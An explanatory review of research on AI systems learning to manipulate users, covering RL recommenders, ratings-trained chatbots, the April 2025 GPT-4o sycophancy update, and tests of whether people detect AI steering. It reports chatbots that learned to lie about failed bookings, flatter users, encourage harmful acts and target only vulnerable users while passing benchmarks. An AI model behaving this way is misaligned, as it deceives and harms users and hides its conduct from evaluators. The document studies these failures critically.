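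Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarisation rule on studies of social media users who saw opposing views, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. Their experiment shows that Q-learning finds and uses such a response when there is one, at least in a problem small enough for the method to reach the best strategy. It cannot show that people respond this way, because they built the rule into the simulator. Industrial recommenders mostly use deep Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a neural network and is not guaranteed to reach the best strategy. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the simulation with recommenders deliberately rewarded for manipulation, and stated that the work was not meant to prove that such tampering was already happening.

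One possible fix is to estimate a user's interests at the start and reward the recommender for the clicks this estimate predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's interests would then not increase the recommender's reward. But a user who became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations for her old interests. To avoid this, the designer has to estimate how her interests would shift naturally, which is also necessary for penalising preference shifts that the recommender induces.

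### How short-sighted training can reward long-term influence

If the trouble comes from counting future clicks, an obvious remedy is to train only on immediate ones. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this is enough, using tiny environments that they call unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code. In one of them, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice and receives these rewards:

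| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's score by one point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Like Monday's political article, cooperation is a sacrifice now that improves the situation later. A myopic agent should defect, so cooperation counts as failure in this test.

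Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* if the learning method would pick it up, given enough capacity and training. An incentive can be present but *hidden*. For example, the incentive to cooperate should be hidden from a myopic agent. A system *pursues* an incentive if it shows the behaviour.

Agents given ordinary myopic training passed the test, but agents often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, this procedure replaces the worst-performing fifth of the agents with copies of the best fifth, then slightly alters every agent's training settings. Each agent still learns only from its immediate reward. But an agent that happens to have cooperated is now in a better situation, so it scores higher and the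 procedure copies it. Selection between agents therefore rewards long-term effects. Failures were more common in larger populations and when selection happened more often.

Population-based training failed even when selection took place after every step, too soon for an agent to have benefited from its current choice. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it tends to be in the better situation when the procedure measures its reward. A myopic Q-learning agent can also keep cooperating, even without selection. It mostly defects after having defected, for a reward of −0.5, and mostly cooperates after having cooperated, for a reward of 0. This can make defecting look no better than cooperating. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

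A second unit test used a program that only makes predictions. The program could make one number easier to predict in the next round by predicting another number badly in the current one. Ordinary training again did not lead the program to do this, but population-based training often did.

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender in which showing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. More accurate recommenders might shift users more however they are trained, so it is more useful to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, population-based training produced larger shifts than ordinary training, but at low accuracy it produced smaller ones.

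Rotating the agents through copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the unit tests, because each agent's sacrifice then benefited the next agent. It did not work well in the toy recommender.

Many companies test several versions of a product on users and build on the winner, which is also a form of selection. Even if each version trains only on immediate clicks, one that has made its users easier to please may score better at the end of the test, but only if users stay with the same version long enough to change. This possibility is an inference from toy experiments, and Kasirzadeh and Evans object that those experiments use different learning methods from current recommenders.

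### Training a chatbot on users' ratings

Chatbot companies collect approval more directly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated a company that repeatedly retrains its chatbot on these ratings. In each round, language models played users who talked with the chatbot and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated ones. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training prevented problems in almost all of the test conversations.

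Harmful behaviour appeared in all four kinds of conversation within a few rounds of retraining. When users said they were tempted by drugs or violence, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a flight booking failed, it claimed the booking had gone through, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel. It learned to agree with political opinions, however extreme. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

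The smoking case comes closest to the two-step example, because the chatbot's reply affects what the user does next, and the user's experience affects later ratings. But Williams and colleagues programmed users who took the harmful action to have a good experience, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and in exploratory runs with up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. The experiments therefore support the claim that ratings can reward manipulation within a short conversation, but they offer little evidence about slow changes in a person over weeks.

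The most important result for detection is that a chatbot can learn to target only vulnerable users. In the conversations about temptation, Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Short descriptions of the users hinted at who was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible. An evaluator who sampled 100 users at random would find two gameable ones on average, and might find none.

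Standard benchmarks did not reveal the harmful behaviour. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were gameable scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. With this filter, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in another family of models, Gemma-2, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

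### Are simulated users too easy to steer?

In all of these simulations, the researchers gave the simulated users a weakness, and the trained systems exploited it. A sceptic can fairly object that the researchers built this result into the design. If no simulated user could be polarised or flattered, the systems would have had no steering to learn, as with the centrist user in the political simulation.

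These experiments test learning methods rather than people. Without being given the information, the recommender learned that right-wing articles would make left-wing users click more later, and the chatbot learned which users would reward bad advice. The experiments don't establish whether real people have such weaknesses, but the bandit game showed that a strategy learned on a simulated player can work on human players.

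Williams and colleagues add that their simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority of users. They say real ratings might reward bad behaviour because people like to hear that they are right, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. Nobody knows the true share of gameable users, but 2% of the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in 2025 would be 10 million people.

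This reply makes a convincing case that training can find a weakness, but a much weaker one about how often it will. The simulated users rate responses far more consistently than real users are likely to, and a weak signal from a small group may disappear among ratings that people give for other reasons. Williams and colleagues ran no tests with real users, citing cost and ethics. They point instead to Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct.

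### Competing for an audience's approval

A later experiment, which included a test on people, was El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers with different biographies each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's choice and, in a variant, also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

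The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, with the largest gain bringing the win rate to 57.5%. They had instructions to stay truthful, but another language model, GPT-4o, flagged more of their messages as harmful in nearly every category. These are the percentages of messages flagged before and after training with the comments included:

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
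|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% in the last row. For Llama, the same training reduced disinformation. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They checked GPT-4o's judgements against human labels on only 20 messages per category, too few to tell whether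 it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable messages or 10%. A constant false-alarm rate would not produce an increase, but not knowing the rate makes the absolute figures uncertain.

In the human test, people compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained versions of Llama and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They picked the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as its 55.9% with simulated readers. This is good evidence that training on simulated approval can win the approval of real people, though nobody bought anything. False claims can explain very little of the gain, because training increased misrepresentation by only about a third of a percentage point. El and Zou note that real users can use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications, so training on their feedback might produce fewer fabrications.

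### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in the widely used product ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

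OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of positive signals from users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A test that measures approval cannot distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one, particularly when training has also rewarded approval. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy at the time.

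A widely used OpenAI model became more sycophantic after an update that gave user approval more weight in training. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the cause is uncertain, and OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, goes further in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

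*Position* (2026) calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on preferences that reward affirmation in the short term. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) instead finds that sycophancy seems to arise mainly earlier, when models learn to predict text and then to imitate example answers. Williams and colleagues started with a model that had already been through those stages and saw its behaviour get worse, so this finding does not undermine their experiments. But it makes sycophancy in a product weak evidence that the developer trained the model on approval or engagement.

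OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that users later regret. But as in the news app example, a longer horizon also increases the reward for making users easier to satisfy.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports whether the update changed what users believed or did. *Position* cites press reports of people whose delusions deepened while a chatbot kept affirming them. These cases are serious, but without a reference condition they cannot show how the same people would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot or with none. OpenAI's test before release did compare versions of the model, and it could have provided some of the missing evidence if it had also recorded what people went on to decide.

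## Can people tell that they are being steered?

The reward-timing experiments offer little evidence on whether players noticed the steering. Dezfouli and colleagues describe how they adapted the software and introduction pages for their tasks, but don't mention asking players what they noticed. Researchers who study shopping assistants have asked people directly whether they noticed steering.

### Two novels and a biased assistant

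*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a January 2024 experiment in which people in the UK chatted for ten minutes with an assistant built on GPT-4. They then made a hypothetical choice between buying two novels by Haruki Murakami, "Norwegian Wood" and "Kafka on the Shore". The researchers randomly assigned which book the assistant promoted and instructed it to stress that book's strengths and the other's weaknesses, subtly and without saying anything false. They recruited 601 people and analysed the 528 who remained after attention checks and control questions.

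One participant told the assistant that they liked fantasy and crime novels. The assistant was promoting "Norwegian Wood", a realistic love story that didn't fit those tastes. It conceded that the other book was closer to fantasy, then asked whether it wouldn't be exciting to try something outside their usual genres. The participant agreed, and eventually called the case for "Norwegian Wood" compelling.

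The share of people choosing a given book was 36 percentage points higher when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the other one. Werner and colleagues conclude that about 36% of people would have switched books if the assistant had steered the other way. That figure is exact only if nobody reacted against the assistant by choosing the book it didn't promote. No group talked to a neutral assistant, so the figure measures the difference between two opposite pushes. If both were equally strong, each moved choices by 18 points compared with a neutral assistant, but one book may have been easier to promote than the other.

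After participants had chosen, the researchers asked whether they had felt the assistant was trying to influence them towards a particular book. About 61% said yes and 39% said no. Those who said yes were asked to name the book, and 96.3% named the right one. To encourage careful answers, the researchers offered a £2 bonus for getting both questions right, paid to a random tenth of participants.

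Steering had a significant effect even on people who noticed it, so noticing gave them little protection. The effect was larger among those who didn't notice, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time). People also weren't randomly assigned to notice or not. Someone who liked the promoted book from the start had no reason to resist it and little reason to become suspicious, which by itself would make steering look stronger among those who didn't notice.

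### Correcting for lucky guesses

A correct answer about steering does not prove awareness, because people who noticed nothing can guess. Suppose a share q of people know the answer and everyone else picks at random among k options. The share of correct answers, p, is then

p = q + (1 − q) / k

and solving for q gives

q = (kp − 1) / (k − 1)

If 61% of people chose correctly between two options, only 22% would have known the answer, assuming the rest guessed at random. With three options, the same 61% would mean that about 42% knew, because fewer guesses would be right.

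Neither result applies to the 61% of participants in the experiment by Werner and colleagues who answered yes to a yes-or-no question. The correction fits the experiment's second question, which offered two books. Of the people who said yes, 3.7% named the wrong book. If they were guessing, about as many others guessed right, so roughly 7% of those who said yes did not know the direction. About 57% of all participants therefore said yes and knew the direction. The formula gives the same answer when applied to Werner and colleagues' own estimate of correct guesses, 78.4%, which assumes that half of those who said no would have named the right book by luck.

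The correction assumes that people who don't know the answer pick each option equally often, but steering can make this assumption false. A bandit player who noticed nothing might name the square she clicked most, and she would usually be right because the steering worked. One remedy is to show her record of clicks to an outside observer and ask the same question. If the observer does as well, her answer is no evidence that she noticed anything while playing. This kind of inference cannot explain the bookshop result. About 68% of people chose the promoted book, so naming their own choice would have made them right about 68% of the time, not 96%.

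A more serious gap is that Werner and colleagues had no group with a neutral assistant, so they could not measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often people say yes when there is nothing to notice. The instructions told everyone that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. A participant could say yes on that basis alone, then work out the direction from memory, since the assistant mentioned the promoted book about 15 times and the other about 9 times.

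### What makes a good awareness test

Psychologists faced these problems long before chatbots, in experiments said to show unconscious influences on choice. Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed that research in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and judged awareness tests by four criteria: reliability, relevance, immediacy and sensitivity.

In a reliable test, factors irrelevant to the behaviour, such as a wish to please the experimenter, don't affect the answers. The hint about the seller's preferences threatens reliability because it could change people's answers without changing which book they wanted.

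Relevance means asking people about the information that drove their choice. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one on the far right. They said they had chosen for quality and denied that position mattered. Newell and Shanks think the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. If people look from left to right and prefer each new pair unless it seems worse than the last, they will end up with the rightmost pair even though they judged only quality.

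People can understand their own reasons and still miss the steering. A bandit player who says "I click the left square because it has paid more often" describes her decision accurately, but she doesn't know that an algorithm put the right square's rewards in rounds when she was unlikely to click it. Asking about her reasons would therefore not reveal the steering, so the experimenter has to ask whether someone arranged the rewards and which square they favoured.

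Immediacy requires asking people during the behaviour or soon afterwards, before they forget. For steering, this conflicts with reliability, because asking about influence halfway through a conversation may create the suspicion that the question is meant to measure. An experimenter could ask a random half of participants early and the rest at the end, then check whether asking early changed participants' choices.

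Sensitivity matters most for interpreting the 39% who said no. A sensitive test makes it as easy as possible for people to retrieve what they know, and studies of the Iowa Gambling Task show how much this can change the result. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of occasional large penalties, while the other two make a profit. Bechara and colleagues asked players open questions, such as what they knew about the game, and found no sign that anyone could tell the decks apart before the 30th card. Maia and McClelland instead had players rate each deck and name the one they would keep if they could have only one. When first asked, after 20 cards, 85% named a profitable deck.

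Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Their critics point to a modified version of the card game in which people learned to make good choices before they could explain them, though the sample was small. Newell and Shanks's review does give good reason to distrust a simple "no". Werner and colleagues asked only those who said yes to name the book, so they could not tell whether the others had a vague but correct idea of the direction of the steering.

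A better design combines a forced choice with an unsteered comparison group. Doyen and colleagues used it to re-examine the claim that reading words associated with old age makes people walk more slowly. In the original study, only one of 19 people showed any awareness of the link to old age. Doyen and colleagues asked people to choose among four pictures of what the words might have been about, and those who had read the old-age words showed significantly more awareness than those who had not. The comparison group accounts for guessing, even if people favour some answers over others, because its members guess too.

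### Shopping without a hint

The share of people who notice steering depends heavily on the setting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the books people saw as "sponsored". They then asked whether people had perceived any bias or steering and, if so, towards which books.

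| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Named books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

The last column covers only people who reported bias. The two approximate figures are Salvi and colleagues' overall detection scores divided by the accuracy of the people who reported bias. The overall scores count anyone who reported no bias as zero.

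The two-book experiment lacked a false-alarm rate, but the search group provides a rough estimate of one. Its members chose sponsored books hardly more often than the 20% expected by chance, yet about 12% of them reported bias. Those who did were only slightly better than chance at naming the sponsored books. Their reports are not strictly false alarms, because sponsored books did appear first in the search results. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its persuasion, reports of bias were only a few points more common than in the search group, although the chatbot moved choices by about 14 points compared with the neutral chat.

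Another group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw "Sponsored" labels beside them, but their overall detection score was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot. If so, the question partly measured what people count as bias, and some people in the other groups who reported no bias may also have known more than they reported. The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the warning and labels, but the drop was not statistically significant.

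Several differences could explain why 61% of people reported influence in the two-book experiment and only 22% reported bias here. Werner and colleagues told people that the seller had preferences, had them discuss the same two books for ten minutes and paid them for correct answers. Their assistant also ran on an older model. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, so neither percentage is a general estimate of how often people notice steering.

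### Defending a choice one never made

People can also lose track of what they chose. In choice blindness experiments, a researcher secretly replaces the option a person chose with the one they rejected, then asks them why they chose it. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped. The 50 participants did the work of annotators, who compare pairs of chatbot replies to produce training data. Each participant made 20 comparisons. After four of them, the next page labeled the rejected reply as the one the participant had selected and asked why it was better. Participants objected that they had not chosen this reply in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked an explanation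 of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which mistakenly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Twenty people showed some awareness of the swaps, but nine of them did not object to any of the four during the task and described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or the questionnaire may have led them to reinterpret something that had only seemed odd. Researchers would count these nine as aware if they relied on the questionnaire, but as unaware if they relied on objections during the task.

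Although 91% of swaps passed without objection, the share of people who were fooled may be lower. In 69 of the 200 trials, the written explanation matched the reply the person had originally chosen, so they still had some memory of it. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either reply, and only 42 clearly drew on the swapped one. Wu used language models to sort the explanations, with manual checks on which reply each one described, and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed reply was not theirs. This test is insensitive by Newell and Shanks's standards. Many of the preferences may also have been too slight to remember.

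The swap shows that an explanation given after a choice can fit whatever is on the screen, so such explanations are poor evidence of what caused the choice. The swap comes too late to steer that choice, but false feedback may affect later ones. Wu cites experiments in which manipulated choices between faces carried over into people's next choices, and secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote.

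### Reports as a detector

When a researcher can run a randomised comparison and knows the target action, comparing people's choices detects steering with fewer participants than comparing their reports. In the e-book experiment, for example, distinguishing concealed persuasion from the neutral chat would take about 180 people per group using choices and around 700 using reports of bias. These figures come from a standard calculation for an 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level. Choices cannot show whether the steering was covert, so the researcher still needs to ask people what they noticed.

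Reports are also useful when the investigator does not know what a system is promoting. Under open persuasion, only a minority of people named books, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, four times the rate expected by chance.

User reports are less useful for detecting steering when a system steers only a few of its users, as did the chatbot that learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded bad advice. Suppose that 22% of steered users and 12% of everyone else report bias, as in the e-book experiment. Among 1,000 users, 20 of them steered, four or five reports would come from steered users and about 118 from the rest. The total would be barely higher than if no one were steered. The reports from steered users might still stand out if those users all named the same product while other users' complaints were scattered across the catalogue.

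## Can steering be read from a person's record of choices?

A choice record lists a person's actions and the outcome that followed each one. Unlike a report of bias, it doesn't depend on the person noticing or remembering anything. In the bandit game, an investigator could count the clicks on the target, but they would need to know which square is the target, and a preference for one square would be expected if that square gave rewards more often. A more ambitious method is to work out from the record how the person reacts to rewards and disappointments, and then look for reactions that unsteered people don't show.

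### Fitting a very small network

The learner model that Dezfouli and colleagues built for the bandit game had ten units. Each unit holds a number, and all ten numbers change at once, which makes it hard to see how an outcome leads to the next choice. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) found that networks with only one to four units often predict choices as well as larger ones. A two-unit network summarises a person's whole history in the game with two numbers.

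After each round, the network updates each unit using the latest choice and outcome:

h(new) = z × h(old) + (1 − z) × n

Here h is the unit's number, n is a candidate replacement, and z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old number to keep. The Q-learning update has the same form, with a constant learning rate in place of 1 − z. In the network, z and n can both depend on the current state, so a surprising reward can have a larger effect than an expected one.

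Fitting works as it does for the learner model. But a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable weights, compared with 2 to 10 in a classical model of learning, so it could fit chance patterns in the data. To guard against this, Li and colleagues used nested cross-validation. In the animal experiments, they split the data into ten blocks of consecutive rounds, set one aside for testing, used another to choose settings and trained on the remaining eight. They rotated the blocks until each had served as the test, and judged the networks only on the test blocks.

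The tiny networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than any of more than 30 classical models, although Li and colleagues describe some of the gains as numerically modest. A network with two units was enough to predict the choices of monkeys picking between two options whose rewards swapped without warning. When Li and colleagues simulated animals that followed a known rule, the networks predicted the choices as well as the rule itself did, and the best network had as many units as the rule had variables. This is good evidence that the method can recover how a subject learns, given enough data.

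The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 rounds per subject before they outperformed the classical models, and few experiments with people last that long. To reduce this requirement, Li and colleagues pooled data across subjects. They trained a large "teacher" network on everyone, then trained a tiny "student" network for each subject to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for that subject. These probabilities carry more information than the choices alone. For one mouse, this cut the requirement from 3,000 rounds to 350. They then applied the method to three human tasks with 150 to 200 rounds per person. Networks with two to four units again beat classical models with the same number of variables, but networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best. These tasks were more complicated than the bandit game, so people's behaviour in them may have been more complex too.

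### Logits, phase portraits and fixed points

To see how outcomes change a preference, Li and colleagues express the preference as a logit, the logarithm of the odds. For a choice between a left and a right square, it is

L = ln(P(left) / P(right))

A logit of 0 means indifference, a positive logit means a preference for the left square, and a negative logit means a preference for the right. A logit L corresponds to a probability of P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−L)). A logit of 1.11 means odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the left square.

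The next step is to plot the change in the logit after a round against its value before the round. Li and colleagues call this plot a phase portrait. It has one curve for each kind of event, and the bandit game has four: a click on the left or the right, with or without a reward. A curve crosses zero at the fixed point, L*, where the event leaves the preference unchanged. If the event raises preferences below L* and lowers those above it, repeating the event draws the person towards L*, which is then called an attractor.

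In one monkey's portrait, unrewarded choices led towards indifference, while rewarded choices led towards a strong preference for the rewarded option. Rewards shifted the monkey's preference further towards one option than the other even though nobody was steering it, so a lopsided portrait does not prove steering.

Suppose a person keeps clicking the left square without a reward, and each click moves their logit 30% of the remaining way to the fixed point, L*. If they start out indifferent, their logit after k clicks is L* × (1 − 0.7ᵏ). The table shows the probability that they will click left next for two values of L*.

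| Unrewarded left clicks in a row | Fixed point at −0.24 | Fixed point at +1.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 58% |
| 3 | 46% | 67% |
| 5 | 45% | 72% |
| Very many | 44% | 75% |

A person with the lower fixed point slowly loses interest in a square that gives no reward, while the same unrewarded choices make a person with the higher fixed point more attached to it.

A plot like this describes a network completely only if the network has one unit, because the logit then captures its whole state. Li and colleagues warn that the plot is incomplete for networks with more units. For example, two people may both be indifferent between the squares now, one because she has found rewards on both and the other because she has found none, and they may react differently to the next outcome.

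Researchers have to search for the fixed points of larger networks by computer. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, looked for states that minimise

|h − F(h, x)|²

where h is the list of unit values, x is the event and F(h, x) is the list after the event. The quantity is zero if the event changes nothing. They started the search many times, from states that the network had passed through while following the person's real choices. This matters because a fixed point far from any such state is a guess about situations the person never met.

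Xiong and colleagues fitted two-unit networks to the choices of 641 unsteered people choosing between two slot machines. In some people's networks, a good payout on one machine lowered the value of the other by as much as it raised the first. In others, the two values moved almost independently, and some networks fell in between. Any method for recognising steered people by the fixed points of their networks has to allow for this much variety among unsteered people.

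### "Attractor Inversion"

George and colleagues used fixed points to look for the effects of steering. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website has two of their abstracts titled *Attractor Inversion*, with the same main figures but different conclusions. Both are probably from workshop papers, which tend to be shorter and more preliminary than main conference papers. One abstract treats choices as built from separable components, which is the theme of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Compositional Learning*. The organisers of another ICML workshop, *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026), accepted papers that authors had also submitted elsewhere, so one study could easily have produced both abstracts.

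George and colleagues don't name their data in either abstract, but the bandit game, the go/no-go task and the steerers trained by reinforcement learning all match the experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues. They fitted networks with four units, the size that performed best in all 25 rounds of their cross-validation.

In the bandit game, the fixed point for unrewarded clicks on one of the squares, "arm 0", was −0.24 without steering and +1.11 with it (the two values in the table). George and colleagues checked the difference with a permutation test, which repeatedly reshuffles the labels "steered" and "unsteered" and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large. This happened in fewer than 1 in 1,000 reshuffles. Fixed points for rewarded clicks did not change significantly (p = 0.396).

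If arm 0 was the target and a positive logit means a preference for it, the shift fits what the steerer does. A player who clicks the target 70 times can find at most 25 rewards there, so at least 45 of those clicks go unrewarded. Players can only reach 70% if they often click the target again after an unrewarded click. A network fitted to their choices will learn this pattern, so the change in the fixed point is at least partly another measure of the steering's success.

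In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for the rare shape, for which the player should not press, moved from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013). For the common shape, several unstable fixed points replaced the single attractor (p = 0.007). At an unstable point, even a slight disturbance pushes a player's preference further away, so it would not settle there.

If a positive logit means pressing, the network's probability of wrongly pressing for the rare shape rises from 6% to 79% at the fixed point. The fixed point describes what the network would do if it saw the rare shape over and over, whereas players saw 35 rare shapes scattered among 315 common ones. The 79% would therefore be a poor guide to how often steered people make mistakes. Steered players in the original experiment made only 11.7 mistakes on average, and even if all of these were wrong presses, they would amount to about a third of the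 rare shapes.

The two abstracts also differ on how much the steering changes. George and colleagues write in one that steerers "reshape the entire attractor landscape" and in the other that steerers change only specific components. The bandit results fit the narrower claim better, because the fixed points for rewarded clicks did not move significantly (p = 0.396). The test could still have missed a small change.

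### What else can move a fixed point

A shifted fixed point is evidence that people behaved differently, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the original bandit experiment, the steered and unsteered players were different people recruited for different studies. The permutation test rules out chance as the explanation for the gap between the groups, but it can't separate the effect of steering from the effect of who took part.

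Experience can also shift the fixed point of a learner whose way of learning stays exactly the same. A Q-learner's logit is

L = β × (Q(target) − Q(other))

If it keeps clicking the target without a reward, Q(target) falls to 0 while Q(other) stays where it was, so the logit settles at

L* = −β × Q(other)

With a sensitivity β of 3, a learner that has found some rewards on the other option and values it at 0.25 settles at log-odds of −0.75, or a 32% chance of choosing the target. A learner that has found none there settles at 0, or 50%. The steerer therefore raises the fixed point just by hiding the other option's rewards. A Q-learner also has a line of fixed points for unrewarded target clicks, one for each possible value of the other option, so the figure an analyst reports depends on where the search begins.

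This cannot fully explain the shift to +1.11, because the value of the other option never falls below 0, so a Q-learner's L* never rises above 0. Something else must make people return to a square that has just disappointed them, perhaps inertia, as in the CATIE model, or a liking for one side of the screen. Fitting the networks to people who played with the same rewards in shuffled order would show how much of the shift is due to the steerer's timing.

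Outside the laboratory, drift in a fitted network has many more possible causes. Suppose a music app's users start returning to a playlist even after skipping several songs. The app may be timing the good songs to keep them there, but the playlist may also have improved, or a redesign may have moved it to the top of the screen. Any of these could produce the same drift.

### Can a baseline predict who is susceptible?

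George and colleagues also claim that the danger is "individually predictable before it begins". They report a correlation of −0.60 between people's baseline fixed points and their susceptibility, with a slope of −0.86 logits per logit. The units suggest that susceptibility means the change in the fixed point under steering. On that reading, people whose baseline is one logit lower move 0.86 logits further on average.

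A negative correlation of this kind can arise with no difference in susceptibility at all. Any fixed point estimated from a limited record contains error. Someone whose true value is −0.2 may, through an unlucky run of clicks, get an estimate of −1.2. A second measurement will probably land nearer the truth, and the person will seem to have risen by a whole logit. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any comparison between a baseline and the change from it, because

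change = later value − baseline

and the baseline's error therefore enters the change with a minus sign.

The published figures suggest that a person's baseline barely predicts their fixed point under steering. The fixed point is the baseline plus the change, so it rises by only 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 logits for each extra logit at baseline. Combining the slope of −0.86 with the correlation of −0.60 between baseline and change gives a correlation of only about 0.12 between baselines and fixed points. Two unrelated sets of numbers with the same spreads would produce a slope of −1 and a correlation of about −0.65, not far from what George and colleagues found. Steering may push everyone to roughly the same level wherever they start, or the individual estimates may be mostly noise, and the correlation is consistent with either explanation.

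Noise is a serious possibility here because a session of the bandit game has only 100 rounds, and Li and colleagues needed 350 even with help from a teacher network.

The two abstracts also don't explain how George and colleagues obtained the individual baselines. The steered players in the original experiment faced the steerer from the first round, so none of them supplied an unsteered record. George and colleagues could have let the steerer play against networks fitted to the unsteered people, in which case the correlation describes simulations. They could have paired each steered person with a similar unsteered one, but then the two fixed points belong to different people, and a slope near −1 would be expected. Or they could have taken a baseline from the opening rounds of the steered sessions, when the steering had already begun.

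The paper also reports that 36% of people resisted the steering and that these people were close to indifferent at baseline. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If −0.24 and +1.11 are averages over the same people, a slope of −0.86 predicts that a person with a baseline of 0 would still rise by about 1.1 logits, only slightly less than the average rise of 1.35.

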